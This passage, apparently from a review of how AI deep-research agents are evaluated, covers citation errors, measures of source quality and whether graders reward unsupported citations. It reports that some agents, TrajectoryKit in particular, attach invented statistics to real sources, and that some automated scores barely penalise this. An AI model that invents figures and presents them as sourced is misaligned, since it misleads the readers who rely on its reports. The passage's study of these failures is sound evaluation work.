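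Hirsch and colleagues compare what each agent wrote with what it had received, and sort the errors into four types:

- **Hallucination.** The agent's input doesn't fully support what it wrote, such as when the notes say 300 pipes and the report says 3,000.
- **Reliance on uncited input.** The agent repeats something that had no source when it arrived.
- **Uncited output.** The input had a citation, but the agent dropped it.
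- **Insufficient citations.** The sentence draws on two sources, for example, but cites only one.

They applied this method to three open-source systems on 20 research tasks. The last column of the table is the share of sentences that failed multiplied by the share of errors that were hallucinations, so it is approximate. All figures are percentages of sentences that need a citation, except in the middle column.

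| System | Citation recall | Share of errors that are hallucinations | Implied share of sentences with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7 | 31 | 13 |
| MS-Agent | 28.5 | 11 | 8 |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1 | 95 | 88 |

MS-Agent had half the citation recall of AI-Q but probably no more hallucinations. Many of its errors were clerical. For instance, its reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes instead of the original documents. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, often attached an invented statistic to a real source. Correcting the citations could fix most of MS-Agent's errors but not TrajectoryKit's invented statistics.

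Hirsch and colleagues attribute 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator. Yet when they sampled each agent's work separately, they found mistakes in 30.9% of the orchestrator's sentences and 70.8% of the researcher's. The results differ partly because many of the researcher's sentences never reach the final report, and partly because the method traces each error backwards from the report and stops at the first agent that made a mistake. If the researcher invented a fact and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, they would attribute the error only to the orchestrator.

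The verdicts also come from a model, GPT-5 mini. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, they matched the final human labels 76% of the time (kappa of 0.62). Two annotators working independently agreed with each other slightly more (kappa of 0.71).

The diagnosis suggested some simple fixes. Telling AI-Q's orchestrator not to use information without a citation raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.6% on 50 tasks. Giving it excerpts from the sources instead of the researchers' notes raised recall to 69.7% and citation precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Each recall figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the gains in recall may be partly due to chance.

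### Whether the source deserves trust

An answer can have perfect citation recall even when its sources are terrible, as the blog about the 3,000 pipes shows. Graders therefore need to measure source quality separately, and the existing measures are only rough approximations of it.

ReportBench compares a report's references with those in a survey that experts published on the same topic. The surveys, which cite 153 works on average, included 38.5% of the references from OpenAI's Deep Research and 14.5% of those from Gemini's Deep Research. A work that the experts cited is probably worth citing, but one they left out isn't necessarily bad, because other experts might have chosen different works.

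DeepScholar-Bench measures how well known the sources are. It takes the median number of times other papers have cited them, divides this by the median for the sources in a human-written text, and caps the result at 1:

$$\min\left(\frac{\text{median citations of the report's sources}}{\text{median citations of the human writer's sources}},\ 1\right).$$

If a report's sources have a median of 20 citations and the human writer's have 100, the score is 0.2. OpenAI's Deep Research scored 0.124 in 2025. The measure favours older papers, since a careful new study has had little time to collect citations. It also doesn't measure whether a source is right for the claim. The utility's report is the best source for the number of pipes, even if no paper has cited it.

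### Whether unsupported citations still earn credit

Readers may reward an answer for having citations without checking them. *Search Arena* (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on pairs of answers from AI systems with web search. People tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages didn't directly support the claims. Answers with more citations may also have been better in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the citations caused the preference.

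The experts who ranked reports for Hwang and colleagues seem to have paid some attention to whether the citations supported the claims. On random questions, their overall preferences matched the judge's citation precision scores on 42.3% of pairs. This rose to about half of the pairs when the experts had just checked five to eight claims in each report. Checking the sources may have made them care more about citations, but there were few pairs, and the questions were different.

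Bad citations seem to barely affect some automated graders' scores. TrajectoryKit's citation recall was a quarter of MS-Agent's, but Hirsch and colleagues describe the two as competitive on RACE, a quality score that a judge produces by comparing each report with a reference. The repairs to AI-Q's citations also left its RACE score almost unchanged, at 52.4 to 52.6. A developer relying on this score alone would have little reason to fix the citations, and might not notice that a system was inventing statistics.

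In CompareDR, Wu and colleagues let the judge request a check of the cited page when a claim could affect its verdict. This takes less work than checking every citation, but the judge has to identify which claims need checking, and it may miss a plausible invented statistic.

An experiment could measure how much credit graders give to citations that don't support the claims they're attached to. Researchers could take a well-cited report and swap the citations between claims, so that the text and the number of citations stay the same but most claims lose their support. A grader that reads the sources should give the swapped version a much lower score.
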